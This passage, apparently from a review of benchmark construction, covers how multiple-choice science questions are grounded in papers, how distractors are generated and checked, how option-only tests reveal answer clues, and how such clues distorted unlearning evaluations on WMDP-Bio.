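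For a smaller benchmark, two reviewers checked 5,000 of the questions. Zhang and colleagues kept the 3,602 that both reviewers approved on every criterion and that then passed a language model's check. Eight models had to identify the type of disagreement from the abstracts. On average, they recognised 51% of the substantive conflicts and attributed another 35% to differences in study conditions. They also mistook 30% of the apparent conflicts for compatible findings. Several of the models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, so they might do better with more reasoning. For now, a verifier that searches for contrary evidence may find it and then wrongly dismiss it.

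One of the substantive conflicts is about ANP, a hormone from the heart. Some studies in rats found that it stimulates renin, a kidney enzyme that helps control blood pressure, and others found that it inhibits renin. Two question-writing agents that opened different papers could write the same stem with opposite keys, and both questions would pass the first three checks. The reviewers chose inhibition as the reference answer.

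A paper is no longer a usable source once the journal retracts it, but language models are bad at recognizing retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles, and the models said that 82% to 88% had not been retracted. They seldom made the opposite mistake, doing so for 55 of 34,070 sound articles when they had the full text. An agent therefore has to look up a paper's status. *MagTrace* (2026) describes an agent that collects published findings about magnetism, with a rule against using retracted papers and potentially predatory journals (which publish for a fee with little real review). The rule applies only to the version of the agent with tools for checking, since the simpler versions could not follow it.

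Corrections are easier to miss, because the paper remains valid and only one number in it changes. If the pipeline compares quotes with a copy downloaded before the correction, the old number will still pass the check. The pipeline would catch most of these cases if it stored each paper's date and version and looked for notices again before each release of the test.

### Putting the conditions in the stem

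Apparent conflicts can be resolved simply by naming the conditions in the question. One of Zhang and colleagues' original questions was how oxLDL, a damaged form of "bad" cholesterol, affects cytochrome c, a protein involved in cell death. It has no single answer because the findings differ between cell types. The revised question asks how oxLDL affects the release of cytochrome c "in human aortic vascular smooth muscle cells", and the answer is that oxLDL increases it. The added words narrow the question without hinting at the result. Given conditions like these in the question and a note on the type of conflict, the eight models agreed with the reference answer 72% to 93% of the time.

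Which conditions matter depends on the field. *MagTrace*'s full agent has to report the temperature at which each magnetic state occurs, since a material can be magnetic when cold and not when warm. For the moss, the stem might need to specify adult plants, two days of drying and the drying speed. The agent can't include a condition in the stem if it never recorded it, so pipelines have to collect conditions early. In *SPARK*, a pipeline that turns papers into training questions, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model record each paper's central claim and the conditions and limits it depends on. Another model call then traces the steps of evidence leading to the claim, and the pipeline writes questions from this outline instead of the full text.

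Stating the conditions is part of making a question self-contained, so that someone who has never seen the paper can understand it. Agents that have just read a paper tend to write as if the solver had it open too, with phrases like "according to the authors". Li and colleagues remove such questions with 21 text patterns and discard any draft that matches even one. The patterns cover several kinds of phrase:

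- mentions of the source, such as "the paper", "the authors" and "this research"
- mentions of supplied material, such as "provided text" and "provided context"
- mentions of hidden notes, such as "supporting evidence" and "internal context"
- reporting phrases, such as "the text states" and "the text shows"
- references to parts of the document

The patterns take little compute, but they are crude. They would reject a reasonable question that began "In the study of mosses" and would probably keep "Which gene does this moss need to recover from drying?", which contains none of the listed phrases but doesn't say which moss it means. Li and colleagues therefore also have a language model judge whether each question can stand alone. By a model's count, 98.6% of the questions were self-contained before this final check and 99.7% after it, compared with 92.4% for the best of the other datasets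 they examined. Human experts put the figure at 98% in a sample of 300.

Removing mentions of the source changes what a question is about. The paper settles "Which gene did the authors find that the moss needs?" because the question is about what one group reported. If it becomes "Which gene does the moss need?", it is about the moss itself, and only the conditions in the stem keep the answer within what the botanists showed. Li and colleagues make this harder by also instructing the model to replace the names of particular samples, instruments and regions with general descriptions. If "*Exemplum aridum*" became "a desert moss", the key might be false for other desert mosses.

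SPARK's questions also have to be more self-contained than a reading test's. Li and colleagues want to train models to reason, so the model that writes the answers sees only the question, which must supply every fact required. Their questions average 378 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 35 in Hu and colleagues' test. A test of searching and reading needs questions that people can understand without the paper but can answer only by consulting it.

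### Storing evidence in ResearchQA

Most of these checks look for a single supporting passage, but papers often state the same finding in more than one place. The result about gene C might appear in the results section, a table and the discussion. Imran and Solanky found that models often cited good passages other than the one on record, and a strict grader would have marked those citations wrong.

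ResearchQA stores evidence by section. Its 6,211 questions cover 494 open-access papers in eight fields, and each question is about one paper. For every section that an answer depends on, Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded up to three quotes, each of which should support the answer on its own. A solver has to cite at least one quote from every required section. Suppose a question about moss requires the age of the plants from the methods, the survival rate from the results and a caveat from the discussion. A solver that cites only the first two sections scores 0.667 for coverage, however many quotes it uses from them. Counting matching quotes instead would not distinguish a solver that missed the caveat from one that cited one good quote where three were available.

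Some questions have no answer because they rest on a false premise. They test whether a solver checks the source or just accepts the premise. One might ask about the placebo group in a study that gave every patient the drug. The premise should be plausible enough to fool a careless reader. The record includes an explanation of what is wrong with the question and, if the paper has one, a passage that refutes the premise.

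Questions with a false premise proved difficult to score. At first, a solver that challenged the premise could cite only passages on a prepared list, and many good refusals failed because they cited other real passages. Imran and Solanky changed the rule so that a solver passes if it refuses entirely or if all its quotes appear in the paper. Scores rose by about 65 percentage points, although the models' answers were the same. The new rule may be too lenient, since a solver that accepts the false premise and supports its answer with real but irrelevant quotes would also pass. Scores ranged from 0.478 to 0.870, but they are consistent with a sample of only 23 questions, so the gap between the top score and the next, 0.783, would be just two answers.

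No independent expert has validated the questions, keys or quotes, which is a more basic limitation. Imran and Solanky spot-checked some of them during development. The matching program can confirm that a quote is in the paper, but checking that the quote supports the key relies largely on Gemini.

### What a single source cannot test

The single-source rule lets a reviewer check a question in ten minutes by opening one paper, and two reviewers who disagree can settle the matter by reading the same page. The rule also makes clear what a solver should have found.

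However, scientists rarely settle an important question from one paper. They compare studies, give more weight to a large clinical trial than to an experiment on cells, and decide whether different methods explain different results. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that models are weakest at this, and a test made only of single-source questions would miss the weakness. When the findings were compatible, the models agreed with the reference answer on 84% to 96% of questions. When the conflict was substantive, they agreed on only 4% to 34%, even though the prompt identified the conflict and told them to choose the better-supported conclusion. In 69% of the failures, the model did not commit to any conclusion.

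But the low scores also show why test writers prefer single sources. For substantive conflicts, the reviewers chose the reference answer by weighing the evidence in the abstracts, and another expert might weigh it differently. For example, the reference answer to one question is that a gene variant increases the risk of bowel cancer. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered that it reduces the risk, citing a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) from the abstracts it had received. It isn't clear that the model was wrong. Answers that differ from the reference but have support in the abstracts made up 42% of Gemini's failures on substantive conflicts. On such questions, a score partly measures whether a model shares the reviewers' judgement.

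Defenders of the single-source rule can reply that single-source questions can be combined into multi-hop ones, as in SciResearcher. Each link in such a chain still has its own source, so a reviewer can check the links one at a time. But if each link is sound 95% of the time, a chain of three is sound only about 86% of the time.

This reply works for questions that require several searches, but not for those that require judgement. In a chain, the solver finds the protein in one paper and what binds to it in the next. The sources never conflict, so the solver doesn't have to decide which to believe. Some of ResearchQA's multi-hop questions come closer to requiring judgement, although each stays within one paper, because the solver must check whether a caveat in the discussion undermines the main result.

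A pipeline could also combine single-source records into questions about several papers. If it has verified what each of four papers found, and under what conditions, it can write a question about which condition explains why the findings differ. When the findings only appear to conflict, that question has a checkable answer that no single paper contains. Zhang and colleagues' dataset already has much of the material for this, since it records the findings and conditions of each relevant study and marks which abstracts support or challenge each possible answer.

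## How are the wrong options made?

Wrong options are harder to ground in a paper than the correct answer. Papers report what researchers found and seldom list what is false, so an agent can usually store a passage that supports the correct answer but may have nothing that refutes the other options.

### What a wrong option must do

A distractor, or wrong option, must be false, and it must tempt a solver who lacks the knowledge the question tests. It must also match the correct answer in grammar, length and level of detail, so that these don't give the answer away.

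Suppose the moss paper also explains what gene C does, and an agent asks, "Why do plants without gene C fail to recover from two days of drying?" The key is "Their cell membranes leak when water returns." If the botanists also measured chlorophyll and found it normal, "They cannot rebuild their chlorophyll" would be a good distractor. Other drafts could fail in several ways:

| Draft distractor | What is wrong with it |
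|---|---|
| "Their cells lose salts when water returns." | It is true, because salts escape through leaking membranes. The paper just doesn't mention salts. |
| "They make too little protective sugar." | Nobody knows. The botanists did not measure sugar, and another group may later find that this is a second cause. |
| "They have no roots." | It tempts few people. Plants with gene C have no roots either, and they recover. |
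| "Chlorophyll." | It is a single word, and the key is a sentence. |

The options about salts and sugar do the most harm, because a solver could lose marks for knowing more than the paper contains. Checking whether the passage entails each option would miss both problems, because the passage doesn't mention either explanation. A well-informed verifier might notice the problem with salts, but only another experiment could settle the question about sugar. Explanations that the same paper tested and ruled out, like the one about chlorophyll, are safer wrong options.

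### Asking a model for wrong answers

The simplest method is to give a model the question and the correct answer and ask for wrong options. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) did this with five open models and about 2,000 questions from university exams and a public science collection. In about 0.5% of cases, a model returned the wrong number of options, repeated one or included the correct answer, and the researchers had it try again. A program can check for these errors, but it won't detect a wrong option that states the correct answer in other words.

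The models' wrong options often matched one another but seldom matched those people wrote for the same questions, so using several models adds less variety than one might hope. If all pipelines write wrong options this way, their tests may all cover the same few mistakes.

Zotos and colleagues also measured how common each option is in Wikipedia. They searched it using only the options, took the top five passages and assigned each to the option closest in meaning. On the science collection, always choosing the option with the most passages was correct for 34.0% of questions with the original distractors, compared with 25% for guessing. With distractors from three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, it was correct for 38.0% to 39.0%, so using a larger Qwen3 model did not remove the clue. With distractors from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it was correct for only 19.4%.

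Human reviewers may not notice this clue. When 106 people guessed which option the public would recognise most widely, they did not favour the options most common in Wikipedia, and on some question sets they tended to choose less common ones.

An older comparison used school mathematics, where teachers know which mistakes pupils make. Feng, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models*, worked with about 1,400 questions for pupils aged 10 to 13. They tried five methods, using GPT-4 for some and the weaker ChatGPT for others, and counted how many of the generated distractors exactly matched a teacher's:

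| Method | Share matching a teacher's distractor |
|---|---|
| Show the model three similar questions with their distractors | 38.5% |
| Have the model reason about mistakes a pupil might make | 30.4% |
| Have the model choose from a list of known errors | 27.2% |
| Train the model on teachers' distractors | 25.3% |
| Train a model to solve the questions and collect its wrong answers | 3.7% |

The last method did badly because the solver's wrong answers were either almost identical to the key or unrelated to the question. The most successful method depended on examples from the same topic. When Feng and colleagues excluded those, its share fell to 26.4%, which suggests that typical mistakes don't carry over well from fractions to rounding.

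An exact match is a strict standard, since a good distractor may be one the teacher didn't think of. In a separate human evaluation, the machine-written distractors were nearly as sound mathematically as the teachers', but they reflected pupils' real mistakes less well. The two kinds were about equally hard for GPT-4, which answered 71% of the questions correctly with distractors from the best method and 72.5% with the teachers'.

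Matching teachers' distractors may be the wrong goal for a test of language models. The distractors need to be wrong answers that a model would be likely to choose if it had not read the paper, and the mistakes of twelve-year-olds are a poor guide to those. Another model's mistakes could be a better guide, in which case the similarity that Zotos and colleagues found would be partly an advantage.

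### Naming the mistake behind each option

A pipeline can have the model state, for each wrong option, the mistake that would lead a solver to it. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) does this for questions on actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance and financial risk. Its sources are Wikipedia articles, not papers, but the method would work with either. One model writes the stem and key from notes on the articles, and another writes three distractors and explains the misconception or slip behind each.

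One of the finished questions concerns a random quantity *X* whose natural logarithm has mean 1.2 and variance 0.09. It defines *Y* = 4*X*² and asks for the mean and variance of ln *Y*. Since ln *Y* = ln 4 + 2 ln *X*, and ln 4 is about 1.386, the mean is 1.386 + 2.4 = 3.786. Doubling a quantity quadruples its variance, so the variance is 0.36. Each distractor corresponds to a different slip:

- *Mean 2.4, variance 0.36.* The solver forgets to add ln 4.
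- *Mean 3.786, variance 0.18.* The solver doubles the variance instead of quadrupling it.
- *Mean 5.172, variance 0.36.* The solver adds ln 4 twice, as if *Y* were (4*X*)².

The wrong options are tempting because a solver that makes one of these slips will find its answer among them. A reviewer can also repeat each slip and confirm that it leads to the stated number.

However, test-takers can find the key without doing any mathematics by combining the most common values in these options. The variance 0.36 appears in three of them and the mean 3.786 in two. This tends to happen when each distractor changes just one part of the key. Replacing the option with mean 5.172 by "mean 2.4, variance 0.18", which combines the errors in the other two distractors, would fix the problem because each value would then appear twice.

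ActuBench also uses a third model, OpenAI's o3, to review all four options and their explanations. It can flag a distractor that duplicates the key or another distractor, is implausible, or is "inadvertently correct". The model that wrote the distractors then has one attempt to repair them, and o3 checks the result.

The reviewer rejected just under half of the sets of distractors. Most of these passed after repair, and Schmidt marked the rest as faulty but kept them. In early trials, he found that a model reviewing its own drafts rejected far fewer, which is a reason to use a different model as the reviewer. But he reports no human check of o3's verdicts, so it isn't clear how many of the rejected sets were faulty or how many faulty sets passed.

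The scores also can't show whether a question has an excellent distractor or a wrong answer key, since either could make models score low. For the final test, Schmidt kept the 100 questions out of 200 that models most often got wrong. On the hardest one, 50 models averaged 7.8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so most of them must have chosen a wrong option instead of guessing.

### Changing a step in a calculation

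A program that calculates the key can also calculate the distractors. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in SDABench, a benchmark of more than 6,500 questions about scientific data. Each type of question has a program that takes a dataset and some settings and returns the answer. The pipeline makes distractors by changing a variable or an intermediate step.

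Imagine a table of survival rates for the moss. The question is how many percentage points average survival falls when plants without gene C dry for two days instead of one. It falls from 80% to 20%, so the key is 60. The pipeline has four ways to get a wrong number:

| Strategy | What it changes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Swaps values or roles between variables | Using the plants with gene C gives 5. |
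| Confusion | Alters one detail, such as a parameter or an operator | Using the median instead of the average gives 52. |
| Randomization | Picks a new set of valid inputs | Comparing one day with three gives 75. |
| Default | Applies simple arithmetic to the number, if the other strategies fail | Doubling the key gives 120. |

The first three numbers are answers to slightly different questions, so a solver that misreads the task may arrive at one of them. 120 is a much weaker wrong option because survival cannot fall by more than 100 percentage points.

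All the options are numbers of the same kind, and a program can check that they differ. Shi and colleagues recalculated the distractors and removed 86 questions in which more than one option was correct or a distractor was nearly equal to the key. Two different numbers can still both be correct. If the stem asked about "typical" survival, the median would be a reasonable choice, so 52 would be a second right answer.

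These distractors can mislead even strong models. On cause-and-effect questions, GPT-5.4 scored 52.75% when it produced the answer itself and 40.75% when it chose from four options, even though choosing allows lucky guesses. The scoring rules differ between the two formats, but the lower multiple-choice score is still a sign that the options drew the model towards wrong analyses.

The method needs an answer that a program can calculate. It can't produce a wrong explanation of why the moss fails to recover.

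### Half-true statements from the same paper

To make a wrong option for a question about what a paper means, a writer can take a true statement from the paper and make one part false. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) had experts do this by hand for the 403 questions in *ELAIPBENCH*, which cover 137 AI papers. The experts' guidelines were to write distractors with misleading phrasing or "partial truths", which agree with the paper in some respects but are wrong overall. A partial truth about the moss might be "Their cell membranes leak while the plants are drying", which has the right mechanism but the wrong time. A solver who only matches words will find "cell membranes leak" in the paper and may choose this option.

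Most of the questions have two or three correct options, and a solver must select all of them and no others. One distractor in a published example may well be true, but it counts as wrong because the paper doesn't support it. This is fair when solvers have the paper and must answer from it. In a search test, where they may use any source, the same option could be another correct answer.

The writers tested each question on three small language models that had the full paper. If any of them answered correctly, the writer had to make the question harder. 67% of first drafts needed this change. Another expert then had to find the correct answer using only the excerpts that the writer had chosen as evidence, and 38% of questions failed this check at first. The project took six months and cost about $7,000, or $17 per question.

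Finally, a third expert read the paper and tried to answer within 20 minutes. The writer earned the largest bonus if this expert got the answer wrong. This bonus rewards subtle distractors but also ambiguous ones. The check on the excerpts offers some protection against ambiguity, although the excerpts might leave out a caveat that the third expert saw in the full paper.

The reader got 209 of the 403 questions wrong, and Dai and colleagues labelled these "hard". They tested 14 models from 2025 and earlier, some of them both with and without instructions to reason step by step. No model got more than two of the 209 right. With four options there are 15 ways to select at least one, so a solver choosing at random would get about 14 right. The models therefore consistently chose answers that the key counts as wrong, and so did the human readers. The distractors may be very good, but another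 expert should check these keys before anyone treats the scores as a measure of understanding.

### Sincere answers from the wrong source

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) obtains wrong options without asking a model to give wrong answers. It has 1,011 four-option questions about computer science papers. A solver starts from one paper, the seed, and follows citations to one or two target papers that contain the answer. For example, the seed might make a claim about an earlier method, and the question might ask what the earlier paper reported about it.

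GPT-5.4 writes the question and key with the seed and target papers in view. It then answers the same question three more times without the target papers:

- *Seed only.* The model sees just the seed paper. A solver that never follows a citation might give the same answer.
- *Wrong paper.* The model sees a different paper close to the seed in the citation network. This corresponds to following the wrong citation.
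- *No context.* The model sees no paper and answers from memory, as a solver might if it didn't bother to read.

The instructions never mention distractors or wrong answers. They require a specific finding in one or two sentences and forbid the model to say that the source doesn't cover the question. The model makes a real attempt each time, and the result should be wrong because the source doesn't cover the question. The distractors are tempting because a solver in the same position would probably write something similar. A wrong choice can also help researchers see where a solver went wrong.

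This method also helps the distractors match the key in form, because each must be a specific finding in one or two sentences. However, only the instructions for the key forbid phrases such as "the paper reports", so an option with such a phrase is more likely to be a distractor.

The weak point is the wrong option that the model writes from memory, because it may be correct. One published example asks about two systems that came before Reflexion, a method in which an agent improves by writing notes on its own failures. They are WebGPT, which answers questions using a web browser, and SayCan, which plans a robot's actions. The answer key describes how each works and reports that people preferred WebGPT's answers to human ones 56% of the time, and that SayCan planned correctly in 84% of tasks and carried them out in 74%.

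The distractor from memory describes both systems in much the same way as the key and also gives the 56% and the 74%. It leaves out the 84% and some details but does not contradict the key. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 chose this option and got no marks. Park and colleagues interpret the choice as the model falling back on memory, but the model had already read WebGPT's results, which the option states correctly.

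#### The checks

Park and colleagues had three other models attempt each of 1,651 complete questions twice, once with only the seed paper. The pipeline dropped 68 questions that the models could answer from that paper alone, because solving them would not require following any citations. Some questions remained even though one of the three models had answered them correctly from the seed paper.

That is a small number, given that the models had to choose an option even when none fitted. If two correct answers out of three were enough to remove a question, blind guessing would have removed about 16% of the questions, or some 260. The models evidently weren't guessing blindly. One option came straight from the paper they were given, and many of them probably chose it instead of the key. The check therefore shows that the seed doesn't make the key more attractive than the seed's own distractor,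 but the seed could still contain some help.

In the other attempt, the models saw the seed and the target papers. They still did not agree on the key for 434 questions, about a quarter, so the pipeline dropped those questions. This should remove questions with a distractor that is also correct, since the models would split between two right answers. But it can miss cases like the one about WebGPT and SayCan. When two options are correct and one is more complete, all three models may choose the more complete one.

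An automatic check of the citation links removed another 71 questions. Seven graduate students from the research team then reviewed the remaining 1,078. Each question had one reviewer and a three-minute limit, and the median review took 88 seconds. The students checked whether the question was clear and answerable, whether the papers supported the correct answer, and whether the list of relevant sections was accurate. GPT-5.4 had prepared a guide for each question, with instructions to verify only the question and the correct answer. Nobody was specifically asked to confirm that the wrong options were false.

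The students flagged 116 questions, and the lead author removed 35 of them, only one because another option was also defensible. The wrong options received little attention, so the true number of questions with more than one defensible option could be much higher.

The last step removed five questions whose evidence could not be located or read, and 27 more because a section of the paper was longer than 70,015 characters, which usually meant that software had merged several sections into one. This length filter did not compare the lengths of the options.

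#### Scores without any papers

Park and colleagues tested 19 models, once with search and reading tools and once with only the question and the options. Guessing would give a score of 25%.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.8% | 18.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 12.1% | 44.1% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 18.3% | 56.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.3 codex | 48.6% | 82.5% |
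| GPT-5.4 | 59.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 73.4% | 89.1% |

Ten of the 19 models scored below 25% without tools. Park and colleagues attribute this to the wrong option drawn from memory, which weaker models confidently choose over the correct answer.

The wrong options work much less well on the strongest models. Gemini-3 Pro scored 73.4% without tools. If it guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer, it would have to know about 65% of the answers to get that score. Tools added only 15.7 points, so its 89.1% with tools is weak evidence that it can search and read. GPT-5.3 codex gained 33.9 points from tools, so its score with tools depends more on using them.

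Without tools, the six leading commercial models averaged 57.5% on the quarter of questions with the least-cited target papers and 54.4% on the quarter with the most-cited. The models may remember the papers, most of which date from before their training ended, but then they should score higher on the most-cited ones. General knowledge of the field or clues in the options could explain this pattern.

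GPT-5.4's score suggests that the options contain clues to the key. One of the distractors is the answer GPT-5.4 gave from memory, yet it chose the key 59.3% of the time once it saw all four options. The keys may stand out because GPT-5.4 wrote them with the right paper in view and could include more exact details, as in the example about WebGPT and SayCan. The prompt for the test without tools also included an instruction to consider how specific each option was. A test that shows models only the options, without the question, would help to separate the effect of clues from that of knowledge.

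GPT-5.4 does not seem to benefit from having written the questions. Park and colleagues built another 91 questions with a different model, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% on them with tools, almost the same as on the questions it wrote itself. With so few questions, the true figure could be from about 70% to 86%.

### How many options are worth having?

More options make lucky guesses rarer, but each added distractor might turn out to be true. The table shows both effects, assuming that solvers who don't know the answer pick an option at random and that each distractor has a 3% chance of being true. The middle column shows the expected gap between two solvers' scores when one knows ten percentage points more of the answers than the other.

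| Options | Score from guessing | Gap in scores | Questions with a true distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5.0 points | 3.0% |
| 3 | 33% | 6.7 points | 5.9% |
| 4 | 25% | 7.5 points | 8.7% |
| 7 | 14% | 8.6 points | 16.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.0 points | 24.0% |

Going from two options to four adds 2.5 points to the gap, but going from four to ten adds only 1.5 and nearly triples the number of faulty questions. The 3% is an assumption, but other small values would give a similar pattern.

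The calculation also assumes that every distractor is tempting. Feng and colleagues observed that some mathematics questions have only one common mistake, so teachers fill the remaining places with options that almost no pupil chooses. If two of a question's four options are fillers, a solver who doesn't know the answer is choosing between the other two and will be right about half the time. Three tempting options would be better. Other questions have more plausible mistakes than places, so a fixed number of options suits neither kind. A pipeline could instead add distractors until the model can't name another mistake that a solver might plausibly make.

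Having several correct options, as in ELAIPBench, makes lucky guesses less likely without adding distractors. If two or three of four options are correct, there are ten possible answers, so a random guess has a 10% chance of being right, the same as with ten options of which one is correct. But a solver must judge every option correctly to get any marks. If a distractor turns out to be true, a solver that correctly selects it gets no marks, even if it judges the other three options as the writer intended.

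## Can models pick the answer without reading the question?

GPT-5.4 chose the key for 59.3% of AgentHop's questions without opening a paper. An options-only test, which some papers call "choices-only", would help to show how much of that score came from clues in the options. In this test, a model sees the options without the stem and has to choose one. Knowledge of desert mosses shouldn't help it choose among gene A, gene B, gene C and gene D without the question.

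Blind guessing among four options scores 25% on average, which is the usual baseline. If half the questions in a test have two options and half have four, the baseline is 37.5%. If B is the correct answer to 35% of the questions, always answering B scores 35%, so 35% is the fairer baseline. On 100 four-option questions, a blind guesser will usually score between 17% and 33%, so luck can hide the effect of a weak clue on a short test. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to 22% to 28%.

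In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested whether four open models could pick the right answers on three benchmarks without seeing the questions. ARC has school science questions, MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer position. LLaMA-2 70B did best, with 58.5% on HellaSwag.

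One possible explanation was that the models had memorized the answers. To test this, the researchers restored the question but either left all four options blank or replaced them all with the correct answer, so that only remembering the correct letter could help. The models' scores fell to about the baseline.

### What clues do to a score

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest. With four options, it guesses a quarter of the other 60% correctly and scores 40 + 15 = 55%. If clues let it rule out two wrong options on each of those questions, it guesses half of them correctly and scores 40 + 30 = 70%.

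Clues that rule out two options also make it harder to tell models apart, just as offering only two options would. If only one model notices the clues, it can rank above a model that knows more answers. Its score of 70% would beat the 62.5% of a model that knows half of the answers and guesses among all four options on the rest.

A tester can reverse the calculation to estimate how much the model knows. In this example, the options-only score would be 50%, because a model can rule out two options without seeing the stem. Subtracting that from the full score of 70% leaves 20 points, and dividing those by the 50 points that were still available gives 40%, the share of questions the model knows. But this works only if clues are equally common in questions the model knows and questions it doesn't. If they are mostly in questions it could answer anyway, they add little to its score, and the formula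 underestimates its knowledge.

### Finding the clues

A short program can look for the most common clues without using a language model. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) give formulas for several of these clues in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* and apply them to questions about videos. Each formula picks an option, and the program counts how often that option is the key. If two options tie and one is the key, the formula gets half a mark.

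| Clue | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Length | Count the characters in each option and pick the longest (or the shortest). |
| Odd one out | Measure how many words each option shares with the others and pick the least similar. |
| Similarity among options | Use the same measure and pick the most similar. |
| Overlap with the stem | Count the words and short phrases that each option shares with the stem and pick the highest. |
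| "All of the above" | Search for this phrase and others like "Both A and B", and count how often they are the key. |
| Key position | Count how often each letter is the key. |

Piercy and colleagues measure the similarity of two options by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. They also count short phrases, which this example leaves out. Suppose the options in the moss question are "Gene A", "Gene B", "Gene D" and "Gene C, which keeps cell membranes intact". The first two share one word, "gene", out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. "Gene A" shares one word out of eight with the long option, so their similarity is 1/8. On average, each short option has a similarity of 0.26 to the other three, and the long one has 0.13. The key is therefore both the longest option and the least similar to the others.

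The opposite rule, picking the option most similar to the others, would give the correct answer to ActuBench's actuarial question, because each wrong option changes just one part of the correct one.

On six video benchmarks, simple rules of this kind scored 2.9 to 9.7 points above chance. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, given the stem and options but no video, scored another 10.8 points higher on average. Passing these rule-based checks is therefore a minimum requirement, since a language model can also use general knowledge and may notice clues that no rule covers. An options-only test also cannot detect overlap between the options and the stem.

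A pipeline can stop the correct answer from appearing too often in one position by shuffling the options, but the letters in an option like "Both A and B" may then refer to the wrong options. Banning such options is simpler, and it also removes a clue, because writers tend to add them only when they are correct.

Some clues are visible in a single option, and others appear only when a model compares several. Balepur and colleagues (2024) separated the two by showing models one option at a time and asking whether it was correct. If a model accepted two options and one was the key, it got half a mark, since it would have had to guess between them. On ARC and MMLU, the models did better when they saw all four options together, which suggests that they were comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with one option at a time. The wording of a single ending may have been enough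 to show whether it was correct, although these models may also have struggled with four long endings at once.

### When the key and the distractors have different authors

HellaSwag was the only one of the three benchmarks in which people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong options. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of text differ in style, and that language models, which learn to predict text, are good at detecting such differences.

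More recent models show the same pattern. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, tested three small open models on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, then replaced every word of the stem with a placeholder. The last column shows how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained.

| Benchmark | Whole question | Stem hidden | Advantage over 25% that remained |
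|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 58.0% | 68% |
| ARC | 91.4% | 40.5% | 23% |
| MMLU | 60.2% | 32.5% | 21% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 26.7% | 3% |

The difference in authors may be only part of the explanation. HellaSwag's options are long and describe parts of a scene, so they also carry more information than the one-word answers in many other tests.

Still, pipelines can easily create the same problem. The key and the distractors have different authors if an expert writes the key and a model adds the distractors, or if an agent copies the key almost word for word from a paper. A key such as "Recovery was significantly impaired in plants lacking gene C" would stand out among three distractors written in a chatbot's smoother prose.

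### WMDP-Bio and the measurement of removed knowledge

Clues can also mislead researchers who want a model to score badly. WMDP-Bio is a public set of 1,273 four-option questions about areas of biology that people could misuse. The experts who wrote it avoided dangerous details, and researchers use the scores as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Some researchers try to remove this knowledge from a trained model, which they call unlearning, and then check whether the score drops.

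In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) noticed that the longest option was the correct answer in 42% of the questions. "All of the above" and similar options were also correct most of the time. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that the longest option was correct in 46% of the questions, perhaps because they measured length or treated ties differently.

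O'Brien and colleagues then gave three open models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three chose the correct answer for the same 405 questions, or 31.81% of the set. If all three had guessed at random, they would have done so for about 20 questions. If they had succeeded independently at their actual rates, the expected number would be about 179. So they were probably responding to the same features of the options. The training data of one model, Llama 3.3, reportedly ends before the questions were published, so memory is an unlikely explanation for its score.

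The researchers studied a different way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, removing documents about it from the training data. They trained small models from scratch with and without this filtering. Their weak filter removed fewer documents than the strong one in the last stage of training.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 answered without the stem | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
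| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

The model with the strong filter scored about 15 points above chance on the full set, which suggests that much of the knowledge had survived, but less than 10 points above chance on the 868 questions. The order of the two filters also reversed, although the gap there is only about seven answers and could easily be luck.

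The conclusion that filtering works was still supported. The unfiltered model also scored lower on the 868 questions, and on both sets the strong filter removed a little under half of the advantage over guessing. The clues mainly distorted the estimate of how much each model knew.

The 405 questions that models can answer without the stem still appear to measure some knowledge. The strong filter, which removed biology from the training data, lowered scores on them by 24 points, compared with less than 9 on the others. The filter should have made little difference if models answered these questions purely from the look of the options.

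In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the same subjects, which shouldn't teach them the right answers. Their scores often rose, which is harder to explain if the options contain no clues. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the field to exploit patterns in the options.

Earlier unlearning studies, even careful ones, have the same problem. Farrell and colleagues counted Gemma, a small Google model, as knowing an answer only if it chose correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. It did so for 172 questions, but for 39 of these it also chose correctly in all 24 orders without seeing the question. The model may therefore have answered almost a quarter of the 172 questions using clues in the options rather than knowledge. A method that disrupted its use of those clues would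 have seemed to remove knowledge.

A score can also drop because a model has become worse at choosing between the options. After Farrell and colleagues applied an established unlearning method to Gemma, the model answered "A" to 62% of the questions, up from 25%. A model that always answers "A" gets about a quarter of the questions right, regardless of what information it retains.

### Working out the missing question

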